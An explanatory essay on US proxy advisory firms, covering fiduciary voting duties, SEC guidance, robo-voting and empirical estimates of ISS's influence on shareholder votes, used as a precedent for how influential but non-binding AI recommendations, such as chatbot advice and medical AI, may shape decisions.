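# Proxy advisory firms as a precedent for influential but non-binding AI verdicts

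## Shareholder votes, proxy advisors and AI verdicts

A proxy advisor is a firm that sells investors research and recommendations on how to vote their shares at company meetings, and often the software that casts the votes. Two firms, Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS) and Glass Lewis, dominate the business in the United States. Most of their clients are institutional investors, such as pension funds and mutual funds, which hold shares on behalf of others. Clients don't have to follow the advice, but companies regularly adjust their governance after considering how the two firms may react, as the corporate lawyers Tsu and Wang observe in *Shareholder Engagement*. The industry dates from the 1980s, so it provides four decades of experience with influential but non-binding advice. AI systems now give similar advice to far more people, on almost any subject.

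### What shareholders vote on

Public companies hold a shareholder vote at least once a year. Around 95% of the items on the ballot are routine, such as electing unopposed directors or ratifying the auditor, according to *Why all the Fuss about Proxy Advisors* (Lux, Choe and Terry, 2026). The contested items are mergers, executd pay, rival candidates for the board, and proposals submitted by shareholders. Shareholder proposals usually fail. Their average support was 27.9% in 2026, according to data from the voting-services company Broadridge reported in *Shareholder support rebounds even as proxy proposals hit new low* (Randall, 2026).

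Only some of these votes are legally binding. Shareholders can block a merger that needs their approval, and their votes decide who sits on the board. The vote on executives' pay, called say-on-pay, is only advisory in the United States, and most shareholder proposals are requests that the board may decline. On pay, then, investors are free to ignore the proxy advisor's recommendation, and the board can still disregard the result of their vote.

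Few shareholders attend the meeting. Most vote by proxy, which means they authorise someone else, usually a person the company has named, to cast their votes as they instruct. Before the meeting, the company sends out a proxy statement, which lists each item to be voted on and the board's recommendation.

Most voting instructions come from institutions. When a person saves through a mutual fund, the fund owns the shares, and its investment adviser, the firm that manages the money, normally decides how to vote them. According to Tsu and Wang, institutions own the overwhelming majority of shares in US public companies and vote at much higher rates than individuals do. The asset managers BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street together cast about a quarter of the votes at S&P 500 annual meetings.

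ISS's *Governance Solutions*, a page on the firm's website, lists 440,000 agenda items at 74,500 meetings, or about six per meeting. At that average, a fund with shares in 3,000 companies has about 18,000 votes to decide, and its manager is expected under US law to decide them in the clients' interest. Few managers could afford to research every item themselves, but a proxy advisor can study a company once and sell the research to many clients.

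### From the proxy statement to the ballot

The sale of Warner Bros. Discovery, an American media group, shows what can follow a proxy advisor's recommendation. In the spring of 2026 the company asked its shareholders to approve a takeover by Paramount Skydance at $31 a share and, in a separate vote, the "golden parachute", the payments executives would receive because of the takeover. The chief executive, David Zaslav, stood to receive up to $887 million, made up of $552 million in stock, cash and benefits and up to $335.4 million to reimburse him for tax, according to TheWrap's *Warner Bros. Shareholders Reject CEO David Zaslav's Golden Parachute*.

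ISS had settled its rules months earlier. Each summer it begins reviewing its voting guidelines. It surveys investors and companies, publishes draft changes for comment, and releases the final changes in November. ISS's *Americas Proxy Voting Guidelines Benchmark Policy Changes for 2026* (2025) appeared on 25 November 2025 and applied to meetings from 1 February. A guideline typically sets a default vote and lists exceptions. For example, ISS's *Concise Proxy Voting Guidelines* (2026) recommends voting for the nominees in uncontested board elections and lists the circumstances that call for a vote against. Analysts apply these rules to public information about the company, chiefly its own disclosures.

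On 8 April, ISS sent its clients a report on the Warner Bros. meeting. It backed the takeover because a competitive sale "provides shareholders comfort that the proposed deal is the best available" (Bloomberg, *Warner Bros. Investors Should Back Sale, Not CEO's Pay, ISS Says*, 2026), but it opposed the golden parachute. Fortune (2026), citing the report, says that more than 94% of the parachute's value came from the tax payment and from share awards that would vest automatically because of the deal. The press reported both recommendations that evening.

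The last step is clerical. ISS's *Form ADV Part 2A* (2025), a disclosure brochure, explains that the firm receives ballots for many clients through an application called ProxyExchange, deals with the custodian banks that hold the shares, helps to execute the votes and keeps the records. Glass Lewis has a rival platform, Viewpoint. The client chooses the voting policy and has the final say on every ballot, but can also let the software vote as the advisor recommends without separate review, which critics call robo-voting.

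On 23 April the shareholders approved the takeover "overwhelmingly", as Axios' *Warner Bros. Discovery shareholders approve Paramount Skydance deal* (2026) puts it, and rejected the golden parachute by 1.44 billion votes to 307.7 million. Both results matched ISS's advice. That alone does not show that ISS caused them, since many shareholders might have objected to $887 million without being advised to. The rejection did not stop anything, because the pay vote was advisory and the deal did not depend on it.

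A board is free to disregard an advisory vote, but its response can become a ground for a proxy advisor's next recommendation against it. Warner Bros. lost a say-on-pay vote in 2025. In May 2026, ISS told clients that the board's pay committee had "demonstrated poor responsiveness to shareholder concerns" after that defeat, and recommended votes against the new pay package and against five directors, according to Bloomberg's *ISS Tells Warner Bros. Investors to Vote Against CEO Pay Plan* (2026). Shareholders again rejected the pay, by 1.31 billion votes to 244.5 million, according to TheWrap's *Warner Bros. Shareholders Reject David Zaslav’s $165 Million Pay Package for 2025*.

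### Reports, recommendations and policies

*Creating Controversy in Proxy Voting Advice* (Malenko, Malenko and Spatt, 2021) distinguishes a proxy advisor's report from its recommendation, though people often say "the ISS report" when they mean the recommendation. The report goes only to subscribers and covers the company's performance against its peers, its governance, and the facts and arguments on each proposal. The recommendation is a single word, "for" or "against", and it often becomes public because journalists report it and the side it favours has good reason to advertise it.

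The guidelines convert the contents of a report into a recommendation, and a good deal of information can be lost in the process. Under one guideline that Malenko and colleagues discuss, ISS generally opposes directors who sit on more than five public company boards. If a nominee holds six undemanding seats and knows the industry well, the report will describe that experience, and a subscriber who reads it may decide to support the nominee. An investor who sees only "against" cannot tell whether the analysts found something wrong or merely counted the seats. Institutions seem aware of this. In a 2012 survey by Bew and Fields, which the same paper cites, they valued the reports more than the recommendations.

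A single advisor may also issue several recommendations on the same proposal. The best known is based on its benchmark policy, which is the advisor's own standard guidelines. ISS also sells seven specialty policies, including one that draws on Catholic and other Christian teaching, one for trade-union pension funds, and one that generally sides with company boards on environmental and social questions. About 380 clients have custom policies, which they write themselves, sometimes with ISS's help. These often lead to different votes from the benchmark. When newspapers write that ISS "backs" or "opposes" something, they nearly always mean the benchmark recommendation.

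### ISS and Glass Lewis

ISS opened in 1985 and first served public pension funds and other investors especially interested in corporate governance. It has changed hands several times. The German stock-exchange operator Deutsche Börse agreed to buy a majority stake in 2020, and in February 2026 it agreed to pay €1.1 billion for the 20% of the parent company, ISS STOXX, that it did not yet own. Deutsche Börse (2026) expected the seller, the investment firm General Atlantic, to exit by the end of March.

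Glass Lewis entered the market in 2003 as an alternative to ISS. Two Canadian pension investors owned it until March 2021, when the private equity firm Peloton Capital Management and the financier Stephen Smith bought it (Glass Lewis, 2021). In September 2026 it merged with Clarity AI, a sustainability-data company, on undisclosed financial terms (Dina, 2026, *Glass Lewis and Clarity AI merge, with Madrid as their AI centre*).

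Glass Lewis says it has more than 1,300 clients. The number for ISS depends on which clients are counted. ISS says in its March 2025 brochure that it helped about 2,000 clients vote at some 51,500 meetings in 2024. Its website gives an undated figure of 4,200 institutional clients. Deutsche Börse's figure of 5,500 covers the whole ISS STOXX group, which sells stock indices and data as well as voting advice.

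The most quoted market share figure, that ISS and Glass Lewis together hold 97% of the market, rests on incomplete data. Shu (2020) traced it to a 2007 survey by the Government Accountability Office, the audit arm of the US Congress. The third-largest firm, Egan-Jones, had not replied, and its share was counted as zero. ISS has said that it cannot confirm the figure, which was repeated at a congressional hearing in April 2025.

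Shu found a better method, which uses the voting records that US mutual funds must disclose. The layout and wording of each filing show which proxy advisory firm's platform produced it. Shu's *The proxy advisory industry* summarises an updated version of the work, which checks the results against the funds' prospectuses. The US Justice Department gave its own figure in August 2026 but did not say what the figure measured.

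| Date of figure | ISS | Glass Lewis | Together | What it measures | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 74% | 22–23% | 96.5% | US mutual fund assets, by voting platform | Shu, 2020 paper |
| 2017 | 63% | 28% | 91% | US mutual fund assets, by voting platform | Shu, 2020 paper |
| 2021 | 48% | 42% | 90% | Mutual fund assets under advice | Shu, later article |
| August 2026 | – | – | over 90% | Not stated | Justice Department |

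The later article describes ISS's share as stable over the decade, so much of the apparent drop between 2017 and 2021 in the middle rows probably comes from the change of method. Shu's figures also cover only mutual funds, leaving out pension funds and all other clients. Despite these differences, the combined share is at or above 90% in every row.

### What counts as an AI verdict

An AI verdict is an AI system's judgement on what to choose, do or believe, given to someone who is free to ignore it. A proxy advisor's recommendation would fit this definition if an AI system had produced it, though some other cases are less clear.

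A voter might describe their views to a chatbot and ask which candidate suits them. If the chatbot names one, that is a verdict, though the voter can still choose somebody else. If it only sets out the candidates' positions, it has supplied the equivalent of a proxy advisor's research report without the recommendation. The difference can be small, since a summary that leaves out half of one candidate's platform may steer the voter as much as a name would. Shareholders can ask chatbots the same sort of question. *AI as the New Proxy Advisor* (2026), by the communications consultancy Kekst CNC, compared the sides that four chatbots took in selected contests for board seats with the recommendations of ISS and Glass Lewis, and concluded that the chatbots could tilt shareholders towards the dissident candidates.

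A public AI fact-check, such as one shown beneath a social media post, is a verdict on what to believe, and readers are free to disbelieve it. The person who wrote the post is in the same position as Warner Bros., because the verdict is meant for other people and stays in place even if the writer ignores it. If the platform then hides every post that the system rates as false, that is the platform's decision and falls outside the definition.

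A diagnostic suggestion to a doctor falls within it, because the doctor may overrule the software. A doctor who does so and turns out to be wrong may have to justify the decision, but "free to ignore" here means only that the person has the authority to decide otherwise. A stricter test, requiring that ignoring the advice have no adverse consequences, would probably exclude ISS's recommendations too. The doctor also decides on behalf of someone else, much as a fund manager votes on behalf of savers, and the patient may never see the advice.

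The fourth case does not count as a verdict. If a credit score below some threshold makes a lender's computer refuse a loan automatically, nobody receives the judgement before it takes effect, so nobody can ignore it, and the score is part of the decision. If the score goes first to a loan officer with real power to approve the loan anyway, it is a verdict, even if the officer confirms nearly every refusal. Robo-voting is very close to the automatic case, because the recommendation becomes a vote without anyone reading it. But the client can see the recommendation beforehand and change the ballot, so it is still advice in form, though the difference may be slight in practice.

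These cases also differ in who can see the verdict. Every client on the benchmark policy gets the same recommendation, and the press usually gets it too, so the company can answer it and researchers can compare it with the votes. In Malenko and colleagues' model, shareholders who have read the full report may learn little about the proposal from the recommendation, but they do learn how other shareholders are likely to vote. A public fact-check works in much the same way.

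A chatbot gives each voter who asks a separate answer, which may vary with the wording of the question and any information the chatbot has about the voter. Candidates it doesn't recommend never learn of the answer, and outsiders cannot easily count how many voters received the same recommendation. In these respects, the answers are closer to custom policies than to benchmark recommendations, because ISS does not publish the guidelines that clients write for themselves. Glass Lewis is moving toward custom policies and will stop offering its benchmark policy in 2027, according to Breheny, Fox and colleagues (2025) in *Glass Lewis To End Benchmark Proxy Voting Policy*.

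## Why advice that nobody must follow is followed

Investors are free to ignore ISS and Glass Lewis, but following them is often easier. Studying every ballot item costs more than most investors can expect to gain from it. Fund managers also have a legal duty concerning their clients' votes, so they can't simply ignore the ballots. Following an outside firm helps a manager show that a vote was honest, and the voting software may cast the recommended vote unless somebody changes it. ISS offers a simpler explanation, that investors agree with its advice.

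### The cost of research

The economist Spatt reports in *Proxy Advisory Firms, Governance, Failure, and Regulation* that companies in the Russell 3000, an index covering most of the US stock market, put about 28,000 items to a vote in 2017. An investor has little to gain from studying any one of them. Suppose a fund owns 0.5% of a company, and the right decision on a merger would make the company worth $20 million more. The fund's share of that gain is $100,000. If the fund's votes have a one-in-a-hundred chance of deciding the outcome, research that corrects a wrong vote is worth $1,000 to the fund. The other shareholders would collect 99.5% of the benefit without paying for the research, which economists call a free-rider problem. The sums are far smaller when a director runs unopposed.

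A proxy advisor can spread the cost over many clients. Spatt adds that the 28,000 items fall under a small number of broad themes, so one guideline can settle many votes. The drawback is that the advice may be too standardised. In a survey of institutional investors by McCahery, Sautner and Starks, cited by Malenko and colleagues, 30% had this concern, while 55% said that proxy advisors helped them make better-informed decisions.

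If investors rely on proxy advisors because research is expensive, small investors should rely on them more than large ones, which have bigger stakes and their own research staff. *Corporate Shareholder Meetings* (2007), a report by the Government Accountability Office, found this pattern in interviews with 31 institutions. Of the 20 large ones, 15 relied mainly on their own research, 14 had a proxy advisor apply a custom policy, and 8 subscribed to more than one advisor. Only one relied heavily on an advisor's research and recommendations. The 11 small institutions were more likely to vote strictly as advised, citing limited resources. Institutions of both sizes said they looked more closely at mergers and executive pay, where more money is at stake.

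The institutions were describing their own behaviour, and few managers would tell government auditors that they vote without doing their own analysis. The sample was also too small to generalise from. But Spatt cites a later study by Brav, Jiang, Li and Pinnington of actual votes, in which smaller fund families were again the most responsive to the recommendations.

### The duty to vote

High research costs alone might lead investors to abstain from voting, as many individual shareholders do. But professional managers lost much of their freedom to abstain between 1988 and 2003.

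In February 1988 the US Department of Labor, which oversees workplace pension plans under a law called ERISA, wrote to the retirement board of the cosmetics company Avon Products. *Proxy Voting by ERISA Fiduciaries* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2020) describes the Avon letter as a response to pressure from chief executives during the takeover battles of the period. The department held that managing a pension plan's shares includes voting them, which brought voting under fiduciary duty, the legal duty to act with care and loyalty in a client's interest.

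The Department of Labor's *Interpretive Bulletins Relating to the Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974* (1994) summarises the resulting duties. The manager of the shares had to consider the factors that might affect their value when voting. Whoever appointed the manager had to check the voting periodically, so the manager had to keep accurate records. A manager who followed somebody else's directions was still responsible for the vote.

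A year later the department reported that declining to vote and blindly siding with management were both inconsistent with the duty, as ISS (2014) recalled in a letter to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator. Those had been the two easiest ways to deal with a ballot. Managers of pension money began to look for help, according to the industry experts GAO consulted, and ISS, then three years old, started to grow.

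The SEC's *Proxy Voting by Investment Advisers* (2003) extended the idea to investment advisers generally. An adviser with authority to vote clients' shares must have written procedures reasonably designed to ensure that it votes in the clients' best interest. It must describe those procedures to clients and tell them how to find out how it voted. The SEC accepted that an adviser might abstain when voting would cost the client more than it was worth, for example if the adviser had to hire a translator to vote on a foreign company.

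Many advisers decided to vote on everything anyway. Brian Daly, who directs the SEC's Division of Investment Management, said in a January 2026 speech, *(Re)Empowering Fiduciaries in Proxy Voting*, that "we will vote all proxies" had become an almost universal policy. Even managers of computer-driven funds, some of whom consider most votes irrelevant to their strategy, often vote because it seems "safer" than abstaining. According to ASPPA, an association of pension professionals, the Department of Labor blamed the Avon letter and its own later guidance for a "misplaced belief" among pension fiduciaries that they must nearly always vote. Managers responded to a duty to take care over votes by casting more of them, so they needed an inexpensive way to decide thousands of extra questions.

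### Legal cover and the 2004 staff letters

Abstaining is hardest for an adviser with a conflict of interest. For example, an adviser might run a company's pension plan and also hold its shares for other clients. If the adviser votes against management, it may lose the pension contract, and if it votes in favour, it may appear to be protecting the contract. In a footnote to the 2003 rule, the SEC said that an adviser that has agreed to vote for clients can't deal with such a conflict merely by not voting.

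The SEC did suggest other solutions. The adviser could disclose the conflict and get the client's consent, apply a fixed policy that left it little discretion, ask the client to appoint someone else to decide, or commit in advance to following the recommendations of an independent third party. The last option was probably the least trouble for an adviser with many clients and conflicts, since a single subscription could cover them all.

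Egan-Jones, a smaller proxy advisor, asked the SEC's staff whether a proxy advisor could be independent if it also sold governance advice to the companies it reported on. The staff replied in *Egan-Jones Proxy Services* (2004) that payments for that advice generally did not affect the firm's independence from the investment adviser, and that a truly independent firm's recommendations "may cleanse the vote of the adviser's conflict". But before following the recommendations, the investment adviser had to establish that the firm was competent and could be impartial, and it was supposed to obtain facts such as how much a company had paid the firm.

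ISS then asked whether advisers had to investigate those payments company by company. The SEC staff agreed in *Institutional Shareholder Services, Inc* (2004) that advisers could instead review the proxy advisory firm's procedures for handling conflicts. Advisers still had to understand the firm's business, assess whether the procedures worked and watch for changes. The staff took no position on whether ISS's procedures were good enough.

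Harvey Pitt, a former SEC chairman, later described how far practice had moved from the rule's purpose. The SEC had hoped that managers would write down a voting policy so that people could later see how well they had kept to it (Hamilton, 2013). After the Egan-Jones letter, a manager worried about conflicts of interest could write a policy of asking a proxy advisor and following its recommendations. Such a policy is very easy to keep to and reveals almost nothing about the manager's own judgement.

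Daly said that SEC actions may have led investment advisers to treat proxy advisors as a "de facto regulatory safe harbor". The SEC's no-action letters dealt with conflicted votes, but in many cases advisers extended this reliance to votes without a conflict. The lawyer Mehta (2018), in *SEC Withdraws No-Action Letters Regarding Reliance on Proxy Advisors*, also thought that the letters had "effectively provided protection".

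Following outside advice never protected managers completely, because it did not excuse a careless or self-interested choice of advice. ISS points to a 2009 case in which the SEC penalised the investment adviser INTECH for voting all its clients' shares under one set of third-party guidelines, although these did not suit some of the clients. INTECH had also chosen guidelines that could help it win business. Still, following ISS probably reassured most managers considerably, since they could show an SEC examiner a policy and a recommendation instead of having to come up with their own reasons for departing from it.

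The SEC's staff withdrew both letters on 13 September 2018, according to Hunton Andrews Kurth's *Proxy Advisory Firm Guidance Withdrawn by the SEC* (2018). The SEC issued fresh guidance in 2019 and 2026. Investors kept using proxy advisors. ISS had more than 1,700 clients in 2007 and says it helped about 2,000 to vote in 2024. This suggests that demand for proxy advice did not depend only on the letters, although client counts don't show how closely investors follow the advice. The 2003 passage on independent third parties also remained in place after the withdrawal.

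### Default settings

Daly observed that many investment advisers make a proxy advisor's recommendations their default voting instructions. Their votes then follow the recommendations unless someone notices the item, forms a view, perhaps gets a colleague's approval, and changes the ballot before the deadline. There may be little time for this because, according to Spatt, managers typically settle their votes shortly after the advisor's report arrives and shortly before voting closes.

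A default can therefore affect even a manager who has done the research, since one who has read the report and mildly disagrees may decide that changing the vote isn't worth the trouble. However, Daly was giving an official's impression and did not measure the effect. A proper test would involve sending the same recommendation to two similar groups of investors, with the ballot already filled in for only one group.

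If a fund writes its own policy and ISS's software applies it, the automatic vote carries out the fund's wishes rather than the proxy advisor's opinion. The distinction can be unclear, however, because custom policies often largely support the recommendations of one of the major firms, according to Spatt.

### Investors who already agree

Daniel Gallagher, then an SEC commissioner, argued that the agency's own rules had led to the rise of proxy advisors, according to the law firm Davis Polk. ISS rejected this in its 2014 letter. The company had opened three years before the Avon letter, and it said most of its clients had signed up long before the SEC's rules. It argued that votes match its recommendations largely because it and its clients want similar things. Eric Komitee, general counsel of the investment firm Viking Global, had told an SEC roundtable that investors often "happen to think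 that way to begin with".

ISS has an interest in this explanation, but independent scholars have given it some support. Choi, Fisch and Kahan, whose study the letter quotes, found evidence that part of ISS's apparent power comes from basing its recommendations on things shareholders already care about. They call ISS an "information agent" and argue that clients would leave if its recommendations became arbitrary. ISS's annual survey of investors should help keep its recommendations close to their views.

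Some investors also often disagree with their advisors. A BlackRock managing director told the same roundtable that the firm opposed 4% of say-on-pay proposals in 2012, when its proxy advisors recommended opposing roughly 16%. According to Malenko and colleagues, shareholders rarely question a recommendation to support management's proposals but frequently depart from a recommendation to oppose them. Both findings are inconsistent with simple obedience. They are weaker evidence about small funds, where the other explanations predict the most obedience.

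A high rate of agreement between votes and recommendations doesn't show whether investors follow the advice or already agreed with it. A better test is a case where the recommendation changes but investors' opinion of the proposal does not. ISS's guidelines sometimes produce such cases, when a numerical cut-off leads to "against" at one company and "for" at another that is almost identical. If investors were only following their own preferences, the two companies should get about the same support. Malenko and Shen made this kind of comparison for say-on-pay votes, and Spatt cites it as strong evidence that the recommendations themselves move votes. Prior agreement is therefore at most part of the explanation.

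Comparisons at a cut-off don't show why investors followed the recommendation. To isolate the effect of legal cover, a researcher could compare managers of other people's money with investors voting their own shares, before and after the SEC's staff withdrew the letters in 2018. If legal cover mattered much, only the managers should have begun to follow recommendations less closely. If research costs mattered, small investors should follow recommendations more closely than large ones, and investors should follow them more closely on minor items, which is roughly what GAO's interviews suggest.

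### The same pressures on users of AI

Of the reasons funds follow proxy advisors, the effort of doing their own research applies most easily to AI verdicts. A citizen choosing a candidate has even less reason to do research than a fund does, because a single ballot almost never decides an election and a chatbot can answer in seconds. AI developers also resemble proxy advisors, since developing a model is expensive but one more answer costs very little. However, a chatbot also makes advice easier to check. The user can ask for the opposing case or the relevant passage of a document, whereas a small fund that doubts ISS has to pay an analyst or a second proxy advisor. The effort of research is therefore a reason to expect heavy reliance on AI verdicts only if people don't also use AI to check them.

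Fewer AI users than proxy advisers' clients have a duty to decide. A radiologist has to report on the scan, and a loan officer has to answer the applicant, but most chatbot users have no such obligation. Someone who asks which candidate to support doesn't have to vote. Most users also gain no legal cover from following the advice, because they are choosing for themselves and nobody will hold them liable for a bad choice. If chatbots influence them strongly, it must be for another reason, perhaps because asking saves effort or because they trust the answer. It is also harder than with ISS to rule out that users already agreed with the advice, since a chatbot that knows a user's opinions may give an answer to match.

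An AI's conclusion becomes a default when software enters it in the form, for instance by putting a finding in a draft radiology report that the doctor must delete in order to disagree. An answer in a chat window is not a default, because the user still has to act on it. The proxy advisors' experience suggests that this design matters, but neither that experience nor the medical experiments on blame show how much. In one of those experiments, the hospital's default AI system gives the advice in every version of the story, so there is nothing to compare it with.

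### Blame for overruling an AI

Two studies have tested whether following an AI's advice gives doctors legal cover. Some legal scholars had expected malpractice law to discourage doctors from taking such advice, because courts tend to favour standard care and an AI may recommend something else. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) tested this idea on 2,000 US adults. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated the study in the United States and extended it to Germany, where courts rely heavily on medical experts they appoint.

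Each participant read about a woman with ovarian cancer who came to harm after chemotherapy. An AI had recommended either the standard dose or a non-standard one, and the doctor had accepted or rejected the advice. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, how strongly they agreed that a reasonably careful doctor could have made the same decision. The table gives the average ratings.

| AI's advice | Doctor's response | Dose given | US adults | German adults | German doctors |
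|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Accepted | Standard | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard | Rejected | Non-standard | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| Non-standard | Accepted | Non-standard | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Non-standard | Rejected | Standard | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |

(The journal prints the 6.07 as 60.07, an obvious slip on a seven-point scale.)

All three groups judged a doctor more harshly for rejecting standard advice than for accepting it. When the advice was non-standard, whether the doctor accepted it made no meaningful difference. The protection AI advice gives is easier to see when comparing doctors who gave the same dose. Americans rated the standard dose 0.42 points higher when the AI had recommended it than when the AI had advised against it, and the gap for the non-standard dose was also 0.42. So the AI's backing helped the doctor whichever dose the patient received. The results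 were less regular in Germany, where the AI's backing made a clear difference for the standard dose among the public and for the non-standard dose among doctors.

A 2025 study of radiologists in the journal NEJM AI found larger effects. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* gives the figures. Two groups of mock jurors, 652 and 682 people, read about a patient suing a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a cancer. The researchers varied whether an AI had also examined the scan, what it had found, and whether the jurors learned its error rate. The percentages are the shares of jurors who sided with the patient.

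| What the jurors read | Brain bleed | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI involved | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI also missed it; 1% of the scans it clears are abnormal | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI found it; half of its alarms are false | 48.8% | 73.1% |

When the AI had found a bleed that the radiologist missed, the share of jurors siding with the patient was 16.6 percentage points higher than when no AI was used. When the AI had missed it too, this did not significantly help the radiologist unless the jurors learned how rarely the AI missed anything. In Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), the study's lead author, Michael Bernstein, warns that radiologists may be worse off legally for missing something an AI correctly found than for missing it when no AI was used. A radiologist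 who expects jurors to think this way has a reason to report whatever the AI flags, even when the flag looks wrong.

Telling jurors about false alarms weakened that pressure. When jurors knew that half the AI's alarms were false, the share siding with the patient fell from 72.9% to 48.8% in the brain-bleed case, and by much less in the cancer case. How a doctor works with the AI may also matter. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, a follow-up by the same team with 282 participants, found that mock jurors were less inclined to blame a radiologist who had reviewed the scan twice.

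These participants judged short written cases on their own, without lawyers or deliberation, and the experiments did not measure whether fear of such judgements changes doctors' decisions. The protection also differs from what the SEC's staff gave investment advisers. The 2004 letters dealt mainly with loyalty, and an outside recommendation helped to show that the adviser had not voted in its own interest, whereas jurors in a malpractice case ask whether the doctor was competent. Jurors also know that the patient was harmed, while a fund manager who overrules ISS may never find out whether the vote was a mistake. Overruling an AI could therefore be riskier for a doctor than overruling ISS has ever been for a fund manager.

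## How much recommendations change decisions

In uncontested director elections, nominees whom ISS opposes get far fewer votes than nominees it supports. *The Power of Proxy Advisors* (Choi, Fisch and Kahan, 2010) measured the gap at S&P 1500 companies in 2005 and 2006. It was 20.3 percentage points for ISS, 6.2 for Glass Lewis, 4.7 for Egan-Jones and 3.5 for Proxy Governance, another small advisor. If the recommendations caused the whole gap, ISS could move about a fifth of the vote.

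But part of that gap may have other causes. A director who skipped a third of the board's meetings would probably lose votes even if ISS did not exist. An investor might also learn of the absences from ISS's report and then make up its own mind. Choi and colleagues use the word "causality" only when an investor treats the recommendation by itself as a reason to vote against a director. They accept that ISS also has some power over investors who use its report but not its recommendation, because it chooses which facts to include.

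Comparing subscribers with people who don't see the advice helps a little in isolating its effect. Larcker and Tayan (2024) cite a study by Brav, Cain and Zytnick in which opposition from ISS was associated with a 51% difference in support among institutions and only 2% among individual investors. If both groups knew and cared about the same things, nearly all the institutions' response would be due to ISS. However, individuals may not know, for example, that a director missed meetings.

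### A low estimate for director elections

Choi and colleagues tried to rule out other explanations by comparing nominees with similar records but different recommendations. The records covered facts that might reduce a nominee's votes, such as poor attendance, seats on many other boards, business links with the company, a recent accounting restatement, or a board's refusal to adopt a shareholder proposal that had won a majority. In these comparisons, ISS's opposition was associated with a 13.1-point drop in support for a nominee with a typical level of expected support. The drop was 17.0 points for a nominee with weaker expected support and 10.1 points for one with stronger expected support.

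They thought these figures were still too high, because ISS's analysts and the voters know things that a database does not record. They might know, for instance, that the audit committee at fault for a restatement has since been replaced.

The second step used individual shareholders as a comparison group. Few of them would have seen ISS's advice on an uncontested election, so any drop in their support for nominees ISS opposed was presumably a reaction to something else. When ISS opposed a nominee, support was 17.7 percentage points lower among institutions and 7.0 points lower among individuals. Choi and colleagues attribute the 10.7-point difference to ISS. Institutions held about 60% of the shares, so the difference amounts to 6.4% of the whole vote. Overall, the researchers estimate that an ISS recommendation shifts 6% to 10% of votes.

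This calculation assumes that institutions would vote like individuals if ISS did not exist. Choi and colleagues suspect that this overstates ISS's influence. Many of the "individual" votes came from brokers whose customers had sent no instructions, and brokers nearly always backed management, so individuals looked less critical of management than they were. Institutions that follow ISS have also often chosen it because they share its views. The calculation could instead understate ISS's influence if some individuals heard of its advice, because the subtraction would then remove part of that influence.

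### The cutoff method

Malenko and Shen compared nearly identical companies on either side of an ISS cutoff. They explain the comparison in a 2018 letter to the SEC, with their full 2016 study attached.

In 2010 and 2011, ISS used share returns to decide which companies' pay deserved a close look. It took each company's total shareholder return, meaning price gains plus dividends, over one year and over three years, and compared both figures with the medians for the company's industry. Only a company below both medians got an in-depth review of its pay. Malenko and Shen combined the two comparisons into one score:

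score = the larger of (one-year return − industry median) and (three-year return − industry median)

The score is negative only if the company's returns were below both medians. Suppose a company trails its industry median by 6 points over one year and by 0.4 points over three. Its score is −0.4, and ISS reviews its pay. If its three-year return had been half a point higher, it would have scored +0.1 and avoided the review, even with the same contract for its chief executive. Companies can hardly control whether their score is positive, because the medians depend on the whole industry's share prices on one particular date.

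Malenko and Shen then compared companies just below the line at zero with those just above it. On their graphs, the share of companies with a negative recommendation is about 20 percentage points higher just below the line, and average support for the pay is about 5 points lower. Most companies below the line still got a positive recommendation, so the whole 5-point fall has to come from the extra 20% that got a negative one. Dividing 5 by 20% gives a loss of 25 points for each of them. In the formal estimate, which uses only companies within 5 points of the line, the share with a negative recommendation rises by 15 points (from 10% to 25%), and each negative recommendation again lowers support by about 25 points.

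The division works only if nothing else that matters to voters changes at the line. If investors were using the same industry medians themselves, for example, companies just below the line should also have lost support in their director elections, where ISS did not apply the rule. They did not, and this is a strong check because the same investors were voting at the same companies. The fall in support at the line disappeared when ISS dropped the rule in 2012. Malenko and Shen also found no jump at the line in company size, profitability, executive pay or Glass Lewis's recommendations.

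Few companies were near the line, which weakens the evidence. The full sample has 2,020 pay votes at 1,932 companies, nearly all from 2011, but the main estimate uses only 403 of them. In this group, crossing the line predicts the recommendation too weakly to meet a common statistical standard (an F-statistic of about 4.5, where 10 is the usual minimum). Wider groups meet the standard and give similar results. The evidence is therefore stronger for a large ISS effect than for an effect of exactly 25 points.

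The effect also varied widely between companies. A negative recommendation reduced support by about 41 points where institutional ownership was spread over many holders, compared with 21 where it was concentrated. This fits the earlier evidence that investors with small stakes rely most on advice.

ISS's opposition to a pay proposal moved about a quarter of the votes but seldom changed the result. All 1,764 proposals that ISS supported passed, and so did 227 of the 256 that it opposed. Average support was 93.2% with ISS's backing and 68.9% without it, so most companies could lose 25 points and still have a comfortable majority.

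### Why the estimates differ

Choi and colleagues studied director elections in 2005 and 2006. Malenko and Shen studied pay votes in 2010 and 2011, when mandatory say-on-pay was new and investors may have needed more help. But the subject of the vote probably doesn't explain the whole difference. Malenko and Shen cite a study of recommendations on directors by Bach and Metzger, which used the passage of shareholder proposals as its source of variation and also estimated the effect at 25%.

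The studies differ more fundamentally in their methods. Choi and colleagues began with all the agreement between ISS and voters and subtracted any that might have another cause, so their result depends on how much they subtracted. Estimates can therefore vary widely. Work on pay votes by Ertimur, Ferri and Oesch, which Malenko and Shen also cite, put ISS's effect at no more than 25%, and at no less than 5.7% if every large institutional holder does its own research. The cutoff method needs no assumption about who does research, and its estimate is at the top of that range.

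Surprisingly, the cutoff estimate is also almost the same as the raw gap of 24.3 points in Malenko and Shen's sample. If investors often reached ISS's conclusions on their own, the raw gap should be clearly larger than the effect of the advice. Malenko and Shen suggest that either few shareholders voted based on their own research, or many did but looked at different things, such as the details of one company while ISS applied general rules. Neither explanation fits well with ISS's argument that its clients simply think as it does, though the estimate is imprecise enough to allow for some independent agreement.

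For pay votes, the cutoff result deserves more weight than the low estimate. The evidence on uncontested director elections is less settled, and an effect anywhere between 6 and 25 points seems possible.

### Contested elections

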